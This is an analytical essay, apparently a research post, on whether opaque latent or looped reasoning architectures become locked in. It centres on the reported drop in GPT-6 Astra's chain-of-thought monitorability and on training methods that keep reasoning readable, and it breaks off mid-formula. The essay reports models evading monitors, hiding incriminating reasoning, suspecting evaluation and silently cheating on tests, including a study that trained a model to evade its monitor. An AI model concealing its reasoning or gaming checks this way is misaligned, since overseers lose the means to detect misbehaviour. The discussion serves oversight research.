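The 1987 Montreal Protocol made it easier for each country and company to give up CFCs because the others were giving them up too. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from the early 1990s a fund helped poorer countries pay for new equipment. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could expect to sell the replacements. The main substitute for refrigerators wasn't yet on the market in 1987, but after the treaty its makers could count on having customers. Such expectations usually favour the established technology. Owners could also keep their old refrigerators until they wore out. The substitute turned out to be a powerful greenhouse gas, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase it down.

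Petrol companies had been adding lead to fuel since the 1920s to stop engines from knocking. By the early 1970s American carmakers needed catalytic converters to meet new pollution limits, but lead ruins converters. Few drivers would buy a car that needed unleaded petrol if they couldn't find any, and few stations would stock it until there were cars that needed it. The US Environmental Protection Agency solved this by requiring larger stations to sell unleaded petrol from 1974, just before most new cars came with converters. Leaded petrol stayed on sale, so drivers could keep their older cars.

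Much of the resistance faded as those cars disappeared. In 1985 the agency ordered refineries to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90% within a year, and let those that moved early sell credits to those that needed longer. The United States banned lead in petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country still selling leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, almost fifty years after American stations first had to offer unleaded petrol. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel, because some of their engines need its high octane rating and the planes stay in service for decades.

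## Whether AI architectures become locked in

The fourth premise of the lock-in argument is that developers who gave up readable reasoning would find it hard to get back. Users can be stuck with a keyboard or reactor design for decades, but a model is much easier to replace than a power station, and AI developers replace theirs every few months.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) was the first well-known statement of this worry in machine learning. Hooker says a research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

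Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time worked through instructions one by one and were badly suited to multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. In the 2000s, researchers started using graphics chips designed for video games, which do many such multiplications at once. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, researchers solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

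Chipmakers have since built chips specifically for neural networks, and Hooker expected this to make unusual ideas more expensive to try. Capsule networks, a 2017 design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on the specialised chips. By the essay's estimates, a new chip took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and made economic sense only if people would use it for more than three years. Chip designers therefore concentrated on models that already had customers.

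Hooker admits it is hard to know how a losing idea would have done on different hardware. It is also hard to know how gas-cooled reactors would have done under different circumstances, which weakens the case for them in the same way.

### Transformers and their rivals since 2020

Hooker thought the next breakthrough might need a different combination of chips, software and methods. Six years later, nearly all leading language models are still transformers. Transformers suit existing chips well because their parallel training relies on large matrix multiplications. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* listed 102 models by September 2026, and only one of them, xLSTM 7B, has no attention layers.

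This fits the hardware lottery, but it would also happen if transformers were simply better. Both explanations applied when the Chinese developer MiniMax tried to move away from ordinary attention, which requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so its computation grows in proportion to the length. The M1 model, which MiniMax (2025) presented that July, mixed the two kinds. Its successor M2, released in October, used only ordinary attention.

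In *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, MiniMax (2025) gave two reasons for the reversal. The first was the merit of the mixed design, which had looked just as good on the usual tests but was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning at larger scale. The second was closer to Hooker's argument, because the software for linear attention was much less mature. In theory, linear attention needs fewer computing resources once a text is longer than a few thousand tokens, but to get that saving MiniMax would have had to solve several engineering problems, such as how to reuse stored results between the turns of a conversation.

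Linear attention has since returned as part of hybrid designs. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters released in July 2026, combines it with a compressed form of full attention. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up production version of the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warned that developers might also neglect text diffusion, which drafts whole blocks of text at once, because their chips favoured transformers. By 2026 there was a text diffusion model, DiffusionGemma, although it is far from the frontier.

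### Weak lock-in or fast imitation?

The parts inside a transformer have changed much faster than the overall design. *LLMs are complicated now* (Barber, 2026) contrasts Llama 3, from 2024, with Nemotron 3 Ultra, from 2026. The early Llama models were neat stacks of repeated layers, while newer models use many kinds of attention and send different tokens through different parts of the network. Mixtures of experts, which *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) traces back to 2017, have also spread. Raschka (2026), in *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog*, added new models from Meta, Aleph Alpha and StepFun in September and October 2026, and all three were mixtures of experts. MiniMax changed its attention mechanism again, choosing sparse attention for M3, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*.

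New designs are still somewhat hard to test. Barber notes that it is practical to test a new kind of attention if it runs 10% slower than the old one, but probably not if it runs ten times slower. So someone has to write reasonably fast chip code for an idea before anyone can tell whether it is worthwhile. FlexAttention makes this easier by generating such code for a whole class of attention designs, but it doesn't help with designs outside that class, so researchers would still have had trouble with capsule networks.

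Each firm also expected to gain from these changes, through lower costs or better performance. The changes show that a firm can abandon a design quickly when it expects to benefit. Returning from latent reasoning to text might mean accepting a more expensive model for the sake of oversight, and no firm in these examples did that. MiniMax comes closest, because it gave up a design that was expected to be cheaper. But it did so to get better answers, which customers notice. They wouldn't notice that a developer could read its model's reasoning again.

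Fast imitation could explain why so many models look alike. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the dates on which open-weight models matched earlier proprietary scores, and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. This lag measures performance, not design, but it suggests that a leader's advantage lasts only months. Firms that follow each other this closely could end up with similar designs even if they could switch freely. The record therefore points to weak lock-in for the parts of a model and strong pressure to keep up. Both would help an opaque design spread quickly, but weak lock-in would also make it easier to remove.

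### What would make latent reasoning hard to leave

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argued in September 2026 that an opaque design would be hard to abandon. Mallen expected further steps in the direction of GPT-6 Astra to lead to models that could reason privately for any length of time. Such models would probably learn concepts that people fundamentally don't understand, and teams of agents might exchange hidden states because this is more efficient than writing. By then, Mallen argued, returning to natural language would be "a huge cost for AI companies".

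Part of the difficulty of returning to reasoning in text would come from competition. Lock-in proper is the difficulty that would remain even if every developer returned at the same time. If a new model takes months to train, the important part is whatever difficulty would remain after that training.

Software and chips would probably add little to lock-in. A model that reasons in hidden states still has to write its answers, so its developer would keep the code for producing text. AI could write much of the missing code. Barber warns that this approach requires a working version to check the new code against, but one already exists for text. Chips designed for feeding hidden states back into the model would be a bigger problem, because replacing them could take two or three years. They would still have to multiply matrices, so in the meantime they could probably run a text model, but less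 efficiently.

Developers might not be able to convert an old model to a new architecture. MiniMax tried to change the attention in a pretrained model, and the result got noticeably worse on long texts. Many of the model's attention patterns had formed early in pretraining, and further training could hardly adjust them. Raschka reports that the developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B got better results by training a looped model from scratch than by converting an ordinary one. The reverse conversion, away from deep latent reasoning, may therefore also require a whole new pretraining run. Such runs are expensive, but leading developers do them anyway.

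Even that is unnecessary for the mildest designs. Wang and colleagues switched off the feedback in their finished model, and it still did about as well as an ordinary one.

Training data could cause a longer delay, because companies train new models partly on text written by older ones. If the best models stopped writing out their reasoning, a developer who returned to text would have answers to the hardest problems but no new worked solutions. But reinforcement learning needs only answers that a program can check, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved its written reasoning that way. The latent model could also write out solutions on request. These might not reflect how it had solved the problems, but they could still teach another model to solve them in writing. The new model would start at a disadvantage, but some extra months of training would probably make up for it.

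It is easier to retrain a model than to change what customers expect. Suppose latent reasoning had cut the price of a task to a third. A firm that went back to text alone would have to charge three times as much as its rivals, however good its new model was. If the cost of a given quality halves every eight months, its prices would be about 13 months behind (log₂ 3 × 8 ≈ 12.7). That would strongly deter a single firm from going back. If all firms went back together, most of this deterrent would disappear, and the main remaining obstacle would be customers whose products worked only at the lower price or higher speed.

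Agents that exchange hidden states would bring back the compatibility problem that kept typists on QWERTY. In a team of 50 such agents, one that could read only text would be unable to communicate with the other 49. A company that runs all 50 could undo the change by replacing them together with one new model. Undoing it would be much harder if agents at banks, suppliers and software firms all depended on a shared format, because retraining one firm's model wouldn't change the others. However, a hidden state has a definite meaning only for the model that produced it or one trained to read it, and that meaning changes when developers train a new model. Text doesn't have to be translated every few months, so it is the more natural standard between companies. Compatibility would therefore create strong lock-in only if someone built a stable format for hidden states and many firms adopted it.

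The problem Mallen raises about concepts could make retraining fail even if every developer cooperated. Suppose a latent model discovered a way of grouping proteins that predicted which drugs would work but matched no known category in biology. A new text model would have to rediscover the grouping and express it in words. This might be possible, since people name new ideas all the time. Mathematicians, for example, write "group" without repeating its definition. But if each idea took thousands of words to define, and the model needed hundreds of them at once, reasoning in text might be too slow to be practical.

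Interpretability research offers a way to test this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one language model to put a hidden state into words and another to rebuild the hidden state from those words. If the second model can't rebuild it well, the words have probably left something out. A good reconstruction is harder to interpret, because the two models learn together and could develop a private code. The latent reasoning models that researchers have studied so far mostly do school arithmetic, and the thoughts that can be decoded from them are familiar numbers. The lock-in mechanism that would be hardest to reverse therefore has the least evidence behind it.

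Lock-in would also take time to develop. A developer that returned to readable reasoning after one generation of latent models would probably lose some efficiency and a few months. Mallen could well be right about a developer that waited five generations, if AI systems had by then made discoveries and built software that only they understood.

### Written reasoning has defences too

The same forces may currently be keeping models reasoning in text. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* suggests that reasoning in natural language could be a strong local optimum, meaning that small changes make a model worse even if a large change would eventually make it better. Pretraining gives a model a rich language to reason in, but the model can't at first interpret vectors fed back as input, which is why Coconut needed its curriculum. Text reasoning also benefits from years of work on parallel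 training, fast text generation and programs that grade written solutions, which is the kind of advantage Hooker describes.

Customer demand does a little to protect readable reasoning. A commenter on *13 Arguments* switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet for one task because seeing its reasoning made it much easier to write good prompts. But as Raschka points out, OpenAI has hidden most of its models' reasoning from users since o1, and this evidently hasn't kept customers away. Developers who need the reasoning to debug their own models have a stronger reason to keep it readable.

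These defences work best against designs that drop text altogether. They do little against looping, which reuses the layers and tools that developers already have. *Qwen 4 Is Looped!* (Titus, 2026), a small project from December 2026, added loops to a finished Qwen 4 model. The version for Apple computers needs only a 22.8-megabyte extra file. General accuracy was about the same as before (82.6% against 82.0%), but the looped model needed half as many reasoning tokens on planning and bug-fixing tasks. This is one developer's test, and anyone who dislikes the result can go back to the original model. But it suggests that developers might, with little effort, remove half of a model's readable reasoning on some tasks.

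The defences also weaken as developers find ways around them. Wang and colleagues' shortcut for parallel training removed one obstacle to short chains of hidden reasoning, and later work could extend it to longer ones. The defences don't ensure that the text keeps its ordinary meaning either, since a model whose English had drifted into a private code could still use every tool built for written reasoning.

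### Irreversibility, small steps and precedent

People who worry about looped models often switch between claims that need different evidence. Mallen's claim is about irreversibility, which can be tested by asking how much developers would lose if they all switched back. Current evidence suggests they would lose little by giving up a few loops or a feedback channel that can be turned off. How much they would lose by giving up long latent reasoning is unknown, because nobody has built a model that uses it at frontier scale.

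Others fear a slope, on which one developer takes a series of small steps, each making the next easier. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned that if OpenAI pushed its technique further, it would have the option of massively increasing the recurrence. A slope can be dangerous without any lock-in, even if every step is reversible. A company might go from two loops to four and then to hundreds, and return to training models that reason in text only after an accident. Whether developers will add more loops depends partly on cost, which has so far favoured stopping at two.

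OpenAI's limited looping could set a precedent without starting a slippery slope if other developers copied it and went no further. CFi.CN's *GPT-6 Astra启用Loop Transformer 算力与AI安全迎新催* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu named looped transformers as a scaling priority in its 2026 interim report and had completed its first experiments. But an interim report covers the first half of the year, so Zhipu had probably started before the news about Astra in September, and it may have drawn its own conclusions from the same published research. Better evidence of a precedent would be a company that had avoided looping for the sake of oversight and changed its mind because OpenAI had gone first.

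## GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over why it is harder to monitor

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the first frontier model reported to loop some of its layers, and its reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This looks like the start of the predicted lock-in, with a leading developer giving up some legibility for a modest gain. But OpenAI's researchers said in September 2026 that the new design hadn't caused the decline. Evidence since then supports them on some points and leaves others open.

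### The leak and the replies

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported on 1 September that a technique used to improve the forthcoming model's performance would also make it reveal less of its thinking. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, traces the claim to an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". The source identified the technique as recurrent depth, in which a model runs the same layers several times before writing a token.

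The news caused immediate alarm. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs an AI safety standards nonprofit, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, also used the word "redlines" the next day.

Nobody had written down a red line against such architectures. Even the 2025 position paper, which Pachocki co-wrote, hadn't ruled them out. Hashim describes the stricter view that no company should weaken readable reasoning even slightly to improve performance, because the norm matters more than any one model's legibility.

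Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X before the model came out that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4" and that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought. According to Kahn, he also expected monitoring to become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a system card that confirmed part of what the critics feared. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Three days later, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work, and wrote that the company's ability to rely on it "is progressively diminishing".

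The critics had therefore reacted to a design choice before OpenAI published any measurements of Astra's monitorability. Some coverage also made the design sound more extreme than it was. A looped transformer still writes a token at the end of every pass, and Astra's chains of thought run to thousands of tokens, but Kahn's article says that a looped transformer's only natural-language output is its final answer. That would be true of a model that reasoned entirely in hidden states.

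### What "within a factor of two" rules out

Pachocki never denied that Astra uses recurrence. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, which amounts to confirming that Astra does some looping. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later, and when Hashim asked for them, OpenAI referred back to Pachocki's post. The replies left out how many loops Astra runs, which layers they cover and how much computing power they save. On 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

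GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half years before Astra. Redwood Research estimates that the depth of ordinary designs grows 22% a year, so it would have doubled in that time (1.22^3.5 ≈ 2). A model released in September 2026 would therefore be roughly twice as deep as GPT-4 even without looping. If Pachocki's figure, the only number OpenAI gave, is right, Astra's opaque serial depth isn't out of line with the ordinary trend.

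Pachocki's claim about the model's depth is harder to check than it should be, because OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's number of layers and his post doesn't explain how he measured depth. A model could also fit his description and still rely heavily on recurrence. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, a new model with 60 layers that ran 20 of them eight times would take 40 + 160 = 200 layer steps, exactly twice as many, and would still fit. Its current depth would be harmless, but its developer would have built and tested everything needed to raise the number of loops, which is what people such as Buck Shlegeris were worried about.

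### What the tests found

The clearest change was that Astra follows instructions about its own reasoning much more often than earlier models. In March, no frontier model had scored above 15.4% on OpenAI's controllability test. The system card compares chains of thought of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens). At that length, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%.

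Because the lengths are matched, each model has about the same number of chances to break the rule, so the scores can be used to estimate roughly how often it does. If a sentence has about 20 tokens, these chains of thought average 50 sentences. If each sentence also breaks the rule independently of the others, the measured scores imply the following.

| Model | Slips per 100 sentences | Success over 200 tokens | Success over 1,000 tokens (measured) | Success over 10,000 tokens |
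|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.0 | 91% | 60.9% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.6 | 69% | 16.1% | Almost 0 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 7.8 | 44% | 1.7% | Almost 0 |

Real slips surely aren't independent, but the pattern is probably roughly right. Astra also tends to write less than Sol on the same task, which puts more of its work in the range where control is easy, so the matched comparison understates the practical difference. Long reasoning still offers overseers some protection. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK AISI's tests, says that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but could not easily keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

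The AISI also measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any steps, rating difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. It estimated about 30 minutes for Astra in the September system card and about 40 minutes in December. No model it had tested before Astra got beyond about 6 minutes.

Greenblatt's earlier trend, based on a different set of problems, doubles every nine months and would have reached about 7 minutes by September 2026. At that rate, the jump from 6 minutes to 40 would take 2.7 doublings, or about two years.

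The system card adds the AISI's caveat that Astra may have seen some of the problems, or similar ones, during training, and that this contamination may have inflated the result. A fairly modest amount of contamination would be enough to inflate it. A model that can solve half of all 10-minute problems without writing, and a fifth of 40-minute ones, has a horizon of 10 minutes. If it has memorised the answers to 40% of the test, it scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 52% on 40-minute problems, and its measured horizon rises to about 40 minutes. The AISI also had little time with the model and couldn't finish its tests of Astra as an agent. Outsiders can't easily repeat the measurement, since OpenAI didn't offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off.

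### Which monitors still worked

In OpenAI's tests, monitors that read only the chain of thought caught less than they had with Sol, partly because Astra wrote less. Monitors that read only actions did somewhat better than before. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that the monitors the company relies on in practice see both the chain of thought and the actions, and "still work reliably". In adversarial tests, however, Astra and some later models from other companies sometimes evaded monitors, mostly on less demanding tasks.

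The decline was also uneven. Astra's chain of thought was as informative as Sol's in some evaluations, and monitorability fell most in tests involving destructive actions, sabotage or health questions. Some critics think this shows the model withholding incriminating thoughts. It could equally be that those tests need less written reasoning than the others, so a model better at working without text would have less to write. The scores alone don't distinguish between these explanations. Oddly, Astra became less monitorable when told to, but telling it to be more monitorable didn't work, although showing one's work sounds like an easy instruction to follow.

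OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and concluded that the risk of evasion may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the reasoning needed for a harmful task can look entirely ordinary. For example, notes on account checks would look normal during a security review.

OpenAI claims that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour, but a model is flagged only if it misbehaves and the monitor catches it. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 90%, it would get 90 flags. Astra would get 45 if it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor was just as good, but also if it misbehaved 75 times and the monitor caught only 60%. OpenAI's monitors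 check actions as well as reasoning and still seem to work, so most of the improvement is probably real, but how much depends on how much monitorability declined. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described safety and monitorability as two ends of a seesaw, which misses that overseers need monitorability to measure safety.

### Was it simply a more capable model?

In September, Korbak said OpenAI believed that the fall in monitorability came from a jump in intelligence, not from training pressure on the chain of thought or a change of architecture.

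Astra was a large jump in capability. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games. More problems will be easy enough for a model that good at mathematics to solve without writing out its reasoning.

"Intelligence" is an incomplete explanation, though, because developers make a model more capable by improving its data, training and design. OpenAI did this with Astra, and recurrent depth was reportedly one of the improvements. If this looping made the model better at working without text, it is true both that capability caused the fall in monitorability and that looping did.

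*An Alien Mind* is more specific. Pachocki gives three reasons why the text is becoming less reliable:

- Reasoning models now spend much of their time talking to people, using tools and working with other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the line between the messages they train and the private reasoning they try to leave alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and at manipulating it.
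- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write nothing.

Architecture is missing from the list. Two months later, it appeared in OpenAI's own research.

### Perplexity and the November study

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token of a text, and perplexity is the usual measure of how well it does. For a text of N tokens, where p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

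perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 64^(1/3) = 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as in an even choice among four options. If a better model gave the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, its perplexity would be 16^(1/3) ≈ 2.5. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

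Perplexity is relevant to monitoring because a model in pretraining has no scratchpad. The record of a chess game lists the moves but not the players' thoughts, so a model that predicts the next move well has to do whatever analysis it can inside one forward pass. The same is true when a textbook skips three lines of algebra. Some gains in perplexity come from knowing more facts or matching an author's style, which needn't help with reasoning. But pretraining also rewards the ability to get from question to answer without writing anything down.

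On 10 November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues published a study of how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect monitorability. They used two proxies for monitorability, both of which they call imperfect: controllability and the ability to reason without a chain of thought (no-CoT capability). Lower perplexity in the base model (the model after pretraining) and some architectural changes improved no-CoT reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability.

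Korbak is also a co-author, for work done before he left the company, so two of the people who had played down architecture in September co-authored a November study that lists it among the causes. The September statements conflict with the study less than they seem to. When Pachocki wrote that monitoring would get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", he meant it would happen even if no one changed the architecture, and the perplexity result supports him. Korbak's claim was stronger because it was about what had already happened to Astra. It could still be true if the architectural effect was real but small. The study's summary refers only to "some architectural changes" and doesn't establish that the effect was small in Astra's case.

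### How far Astra lies above the trend

In a post on 5 December, draganover collects evidence that a base model's perplexity strongly predicts what the finished model can do without a chain of thought, and argues that architectural improvements such as looping can raise this ability further. The post's figures also appear in Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), but that is a summary on an AI-written site, so the post is the better source for them.

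According to that account, the post checked the relationship on 25 open-weight models. It estimated perplexity on private code, documents and chat messages, which was sensible because a model would predict text it had been trained on too well. One OpenAI model had an estimated no-CoT horizon of 25 minutes, with a margin of error from 15 to 50 minutes. On the same trend, models would reach an hour in 2027.

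OpenAI drew its trend line through data that included Astra, and Astra looked normal. The post redrew the line using only earlier models, which put Astra about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about 8 above it on another.

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether Astra is included when fitting the trend line. Suppose four models, each better than the last by the same step in perplexity, have horizons of 0.75, 1.5, 3 and 6 minutes. The trend predicts 12 minutes for the fifth. If the fifth model's horizon is actually 40 minutes, it is 3.3 times above the line. But including that model in the fit makes the line steeper and raises the prediction to about 25 minutes, so the same model is only 1.6 times above the trend.

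Measuring the gap in standard deviations can also make it look larger than it is. The unit is the points' usual scatter around the line, so if the earlier models sat very close to it, even a moderate gap would be many standard deviations. If the typical scatter were 15%, 6.6 standard deviations would be a factor of about 2.5, which is still a lot for one generation.

Looping is an obvious possible explanation for the excess, since it adds steps to each pass without necessarily lowering perplexity as much. Contamination could also explain the result on one benchmark, but it is less plausible now that a second model exceeds the trend on a different test. OpenAI may also have changed other parts of the architecture, or used post-training that helps its models answer immediately. GPT-6.2 Astra presumably shares much of its predecessor's design and data, so its results don't show which explanation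 is right.

The size of Astra's jump is a reason to doubt that looping explains all of it. In small looped models, accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of layer steps, so each doubling of depth would normally add the same fixed improvement. One doubling seems unlikely to turn 6 minutes into 40 by itself. Only OpenAI could settle the matter, by training a second Astra that runs every layer once, with the same data and computing power.

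Another weakness of the perplexity argument is that scale could explain the correlation between perplexity and no-CoT ability. Larger models with more training have lower perplexity and do better at nearly everything else, so a strong correlation would appear even if perplexity itself had no effect. This hardly matters for forecasting, but it is important to a developer who wants to keep improving its pretraining without raising no-CoT ability, because a correlation across finished models can't show whether that is possible.

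If no-CoT ability does rise as perplexity falls, it will be hard to limit. According to Barlark's summary, the post concludes that halting the growth of no-CoT ability would probably require halting improvements in perplexity, and that even this would not be enough, because other changes could still raise no-CoT ability. Lowering perplexity is the purpose of pretraining, so no company can give it up as it might give up a few loops.

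### Why Astra controls its reasoning so well

Looping is an even poorer explanation for the rise in controllability from 16.1% to 60.9%. Extra passes through the layers might help a model keep track of an instruction while it works on something else, but nobody has shown this. The rise is better evidence of a change in training.

Reinforcement learning is the main suspected cause, although OpenAI's own earlier work suggested the opposite effect. In the March experiments, controllability fell more than tenfold while a 7-billion-parameter open model was trained on mathematics. Astra's controllability rose during training, and the November study confirms that this can happen.

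The two results may not conflict. A small model that only solves equations gets no practice at adjusting its writing to instructions. A frontier model learns to write messages to users, briefs for other agents and notes in a required format, and it uses the same weights for its private reasoning. This is the blurred boundary in Pachocki's essay. OpenAI could keep its rule against rewarding particular chains of thought and still teach the model to control them by teaching it to control its other writing. This explanation fits the evidence but remains a hypothesis. OpenAI said in its system card that it was investigating what caused the increase and whether future training could reverse it.

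Model-generated data may work in a similar way. Human writing contains few examples of a reasoning model at work, while the output of earlier models contains a great many, so a base model trained partly on that output may learn more about how its own reasoning is supposed to look. The web also now contains years of discussion about laboratories reading chains of thought. Learning from this discussion that its reasoning is being read wouldn't give a model the ability to change that reasoning, but it might prompt the model to do so.

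Controllability tests measure what a model can do when told, which is separate from what it is inclined to do. The AISI's results have the same limitation, and 凤凰网科技 notes that they don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use. However, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching, which is a little closer to an unrequested change in behaviour.

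### Small steps and later models

The case is mixed evidence for the lock-in argument. OpenAI adopted a less readable design for efficiency, as the argument predicts. But OpenAI also says it limited the looping, as a firm would if it needed readable reasoning. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has hidden its models' chains of thought from users since o1-preview mainly to avoid pressure to make them presentable, which a company that cared only about efficiency would have had no reason to do.

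Small changes between models can add up unnoticed unless each model is compared with the same baseline. Pachocki compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's, while the system card compares Astra's monitorability with that of the models just before it. If each generation were 25% deeper than the last, no single release would look alarming, but after four generations the depth would have grown by a factor of 2.4 (1.25⁴).

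One worry about precedent is that rivals may copy OpenAI's design for the gains they believe it brought. Kahn writes that studies have found looped transformers matching standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The comparisons that held computation equal range from a loss to a saving of 18%. An executive who believes the larger savings has a much stronger reason to follow OpenAI than the research supports. Kahn also writes that obscuring part of a model's reasoning makes it harder for competitors to copy the model by training on its outputs. OpenAI already gets most of that benefit by hiding the reasoning text, but the added protection might appeal to a company that shows its models' reasoning to customers.

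No later model has yet shown a shift towards long hidden reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra's position above the perplexity trend suggests that whatever raised no-CoT ability in September was still raising it in November, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI added loops. The system card had warned that if monitorability kept falling like this in future generations, the company would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

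Evidence from other companies' models suggests that reasoning can become harder to monitor for reasons that have little to do with looping. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions. In AISI tests, the model wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. In 96% of the runs of one pre-release evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. Overseers knew about these suspicions only because the models had written them down, so the text was still useful in both cases. But a model's reasoning is less reliable evidence of how it thinks when the model expects someone to read it, and this can happen in any architecture.

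The AISI warned in May 2026 that oversight was likely to erode without intervention, and the weakening that Taylor and colleagues reported in December wasn't confined to OpenAI's models. If Gemini 4 Argon turns out to run every layer once, that would be good evidence for Pachocki's view that monitoring gets harder with or without new architectures. It would also mean that removing the loops from a developer's next model would recover only part of the monitorability that Astra lost.

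## Training and design methods that keep reasoning readable

Some technical measures limit what a new architecture can do without writing. Others counter the effects of capability, which would remain even if a developer removed every loop from the architecture. Developers already use one measure of the second kind when they avoid rewarding or penalizing the content of the chain of thought.

### Keeping rewards off the reasoning

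Under this rule, the grading program sees a model's answers and actions but not its reasoning. To see why the rule exists, suppose a programming task earns 1 point if the code passes the tests, and the developer subtracts 1 point whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in the reasoning. A model that can solve the task honestly 10% of the time has three options:

- work honestly: 0.1 points on average
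- cheat and write down the plan: 1 − 1 = 0
- cheat without writing down the plan: 1

The penalty removes the reward for open cheating, but silent cheating gets ten times the reward of honest work. Training may reduce cheating at first, while silent attempts are rare. Once a few occur, further training makes them more common.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, deliberately produced this outcome. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for passing the tests it could see and evading a monitor that read its reasoning. On new problems, 86.3% of its programs passed the visible tests but failed the full set, and the monitor caught 1.4% of these. This model was the worst of three they trained.

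Training can still put pressure on a model's reasoning even if developers keep the monitor out of it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen when only safe-looking outputs are rewarded. First, the effects of training on answers can spill over into the reasoning, as the 2025 position paper warned. Second, safe-looking thoughts make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces them along with the answer. A developer could in principle weaken the second effect by letting the reward for an output adjust only how the model writes outputs.

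Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce monitorability, however. In two of its frontier training runs, OpenAI found that monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that such early gains depend heavily on the training data, particularly its diversity and whether it includes practice at following instructions. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* tries to explain why earlier experiments disagreed. One plausible factor is whether the forbidden thought helps the model earn the rest of its reward, as the plan to cheat does in the example above.

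OpenAI has also broken the rule by accident, by grading chains of thought in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It later found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

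GPT-6 Astra shows the limits of the rule against directly grading the chain of thought. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did no significant grading of this kind, yet Astra controls its reasoning far better than earlier models. The rule also keeps developers from simply training away bad habits they find in the reasoning. A strict version would exclude length penalties too, which save money on every answer.

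### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues propose a separate stage of training, after the usual ones, that makes the reasoning more useful to a monitor. It rewards a chain of thought for containing information about what the model does next. The quantity they try to increase is the conditional mutual information between the two:

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

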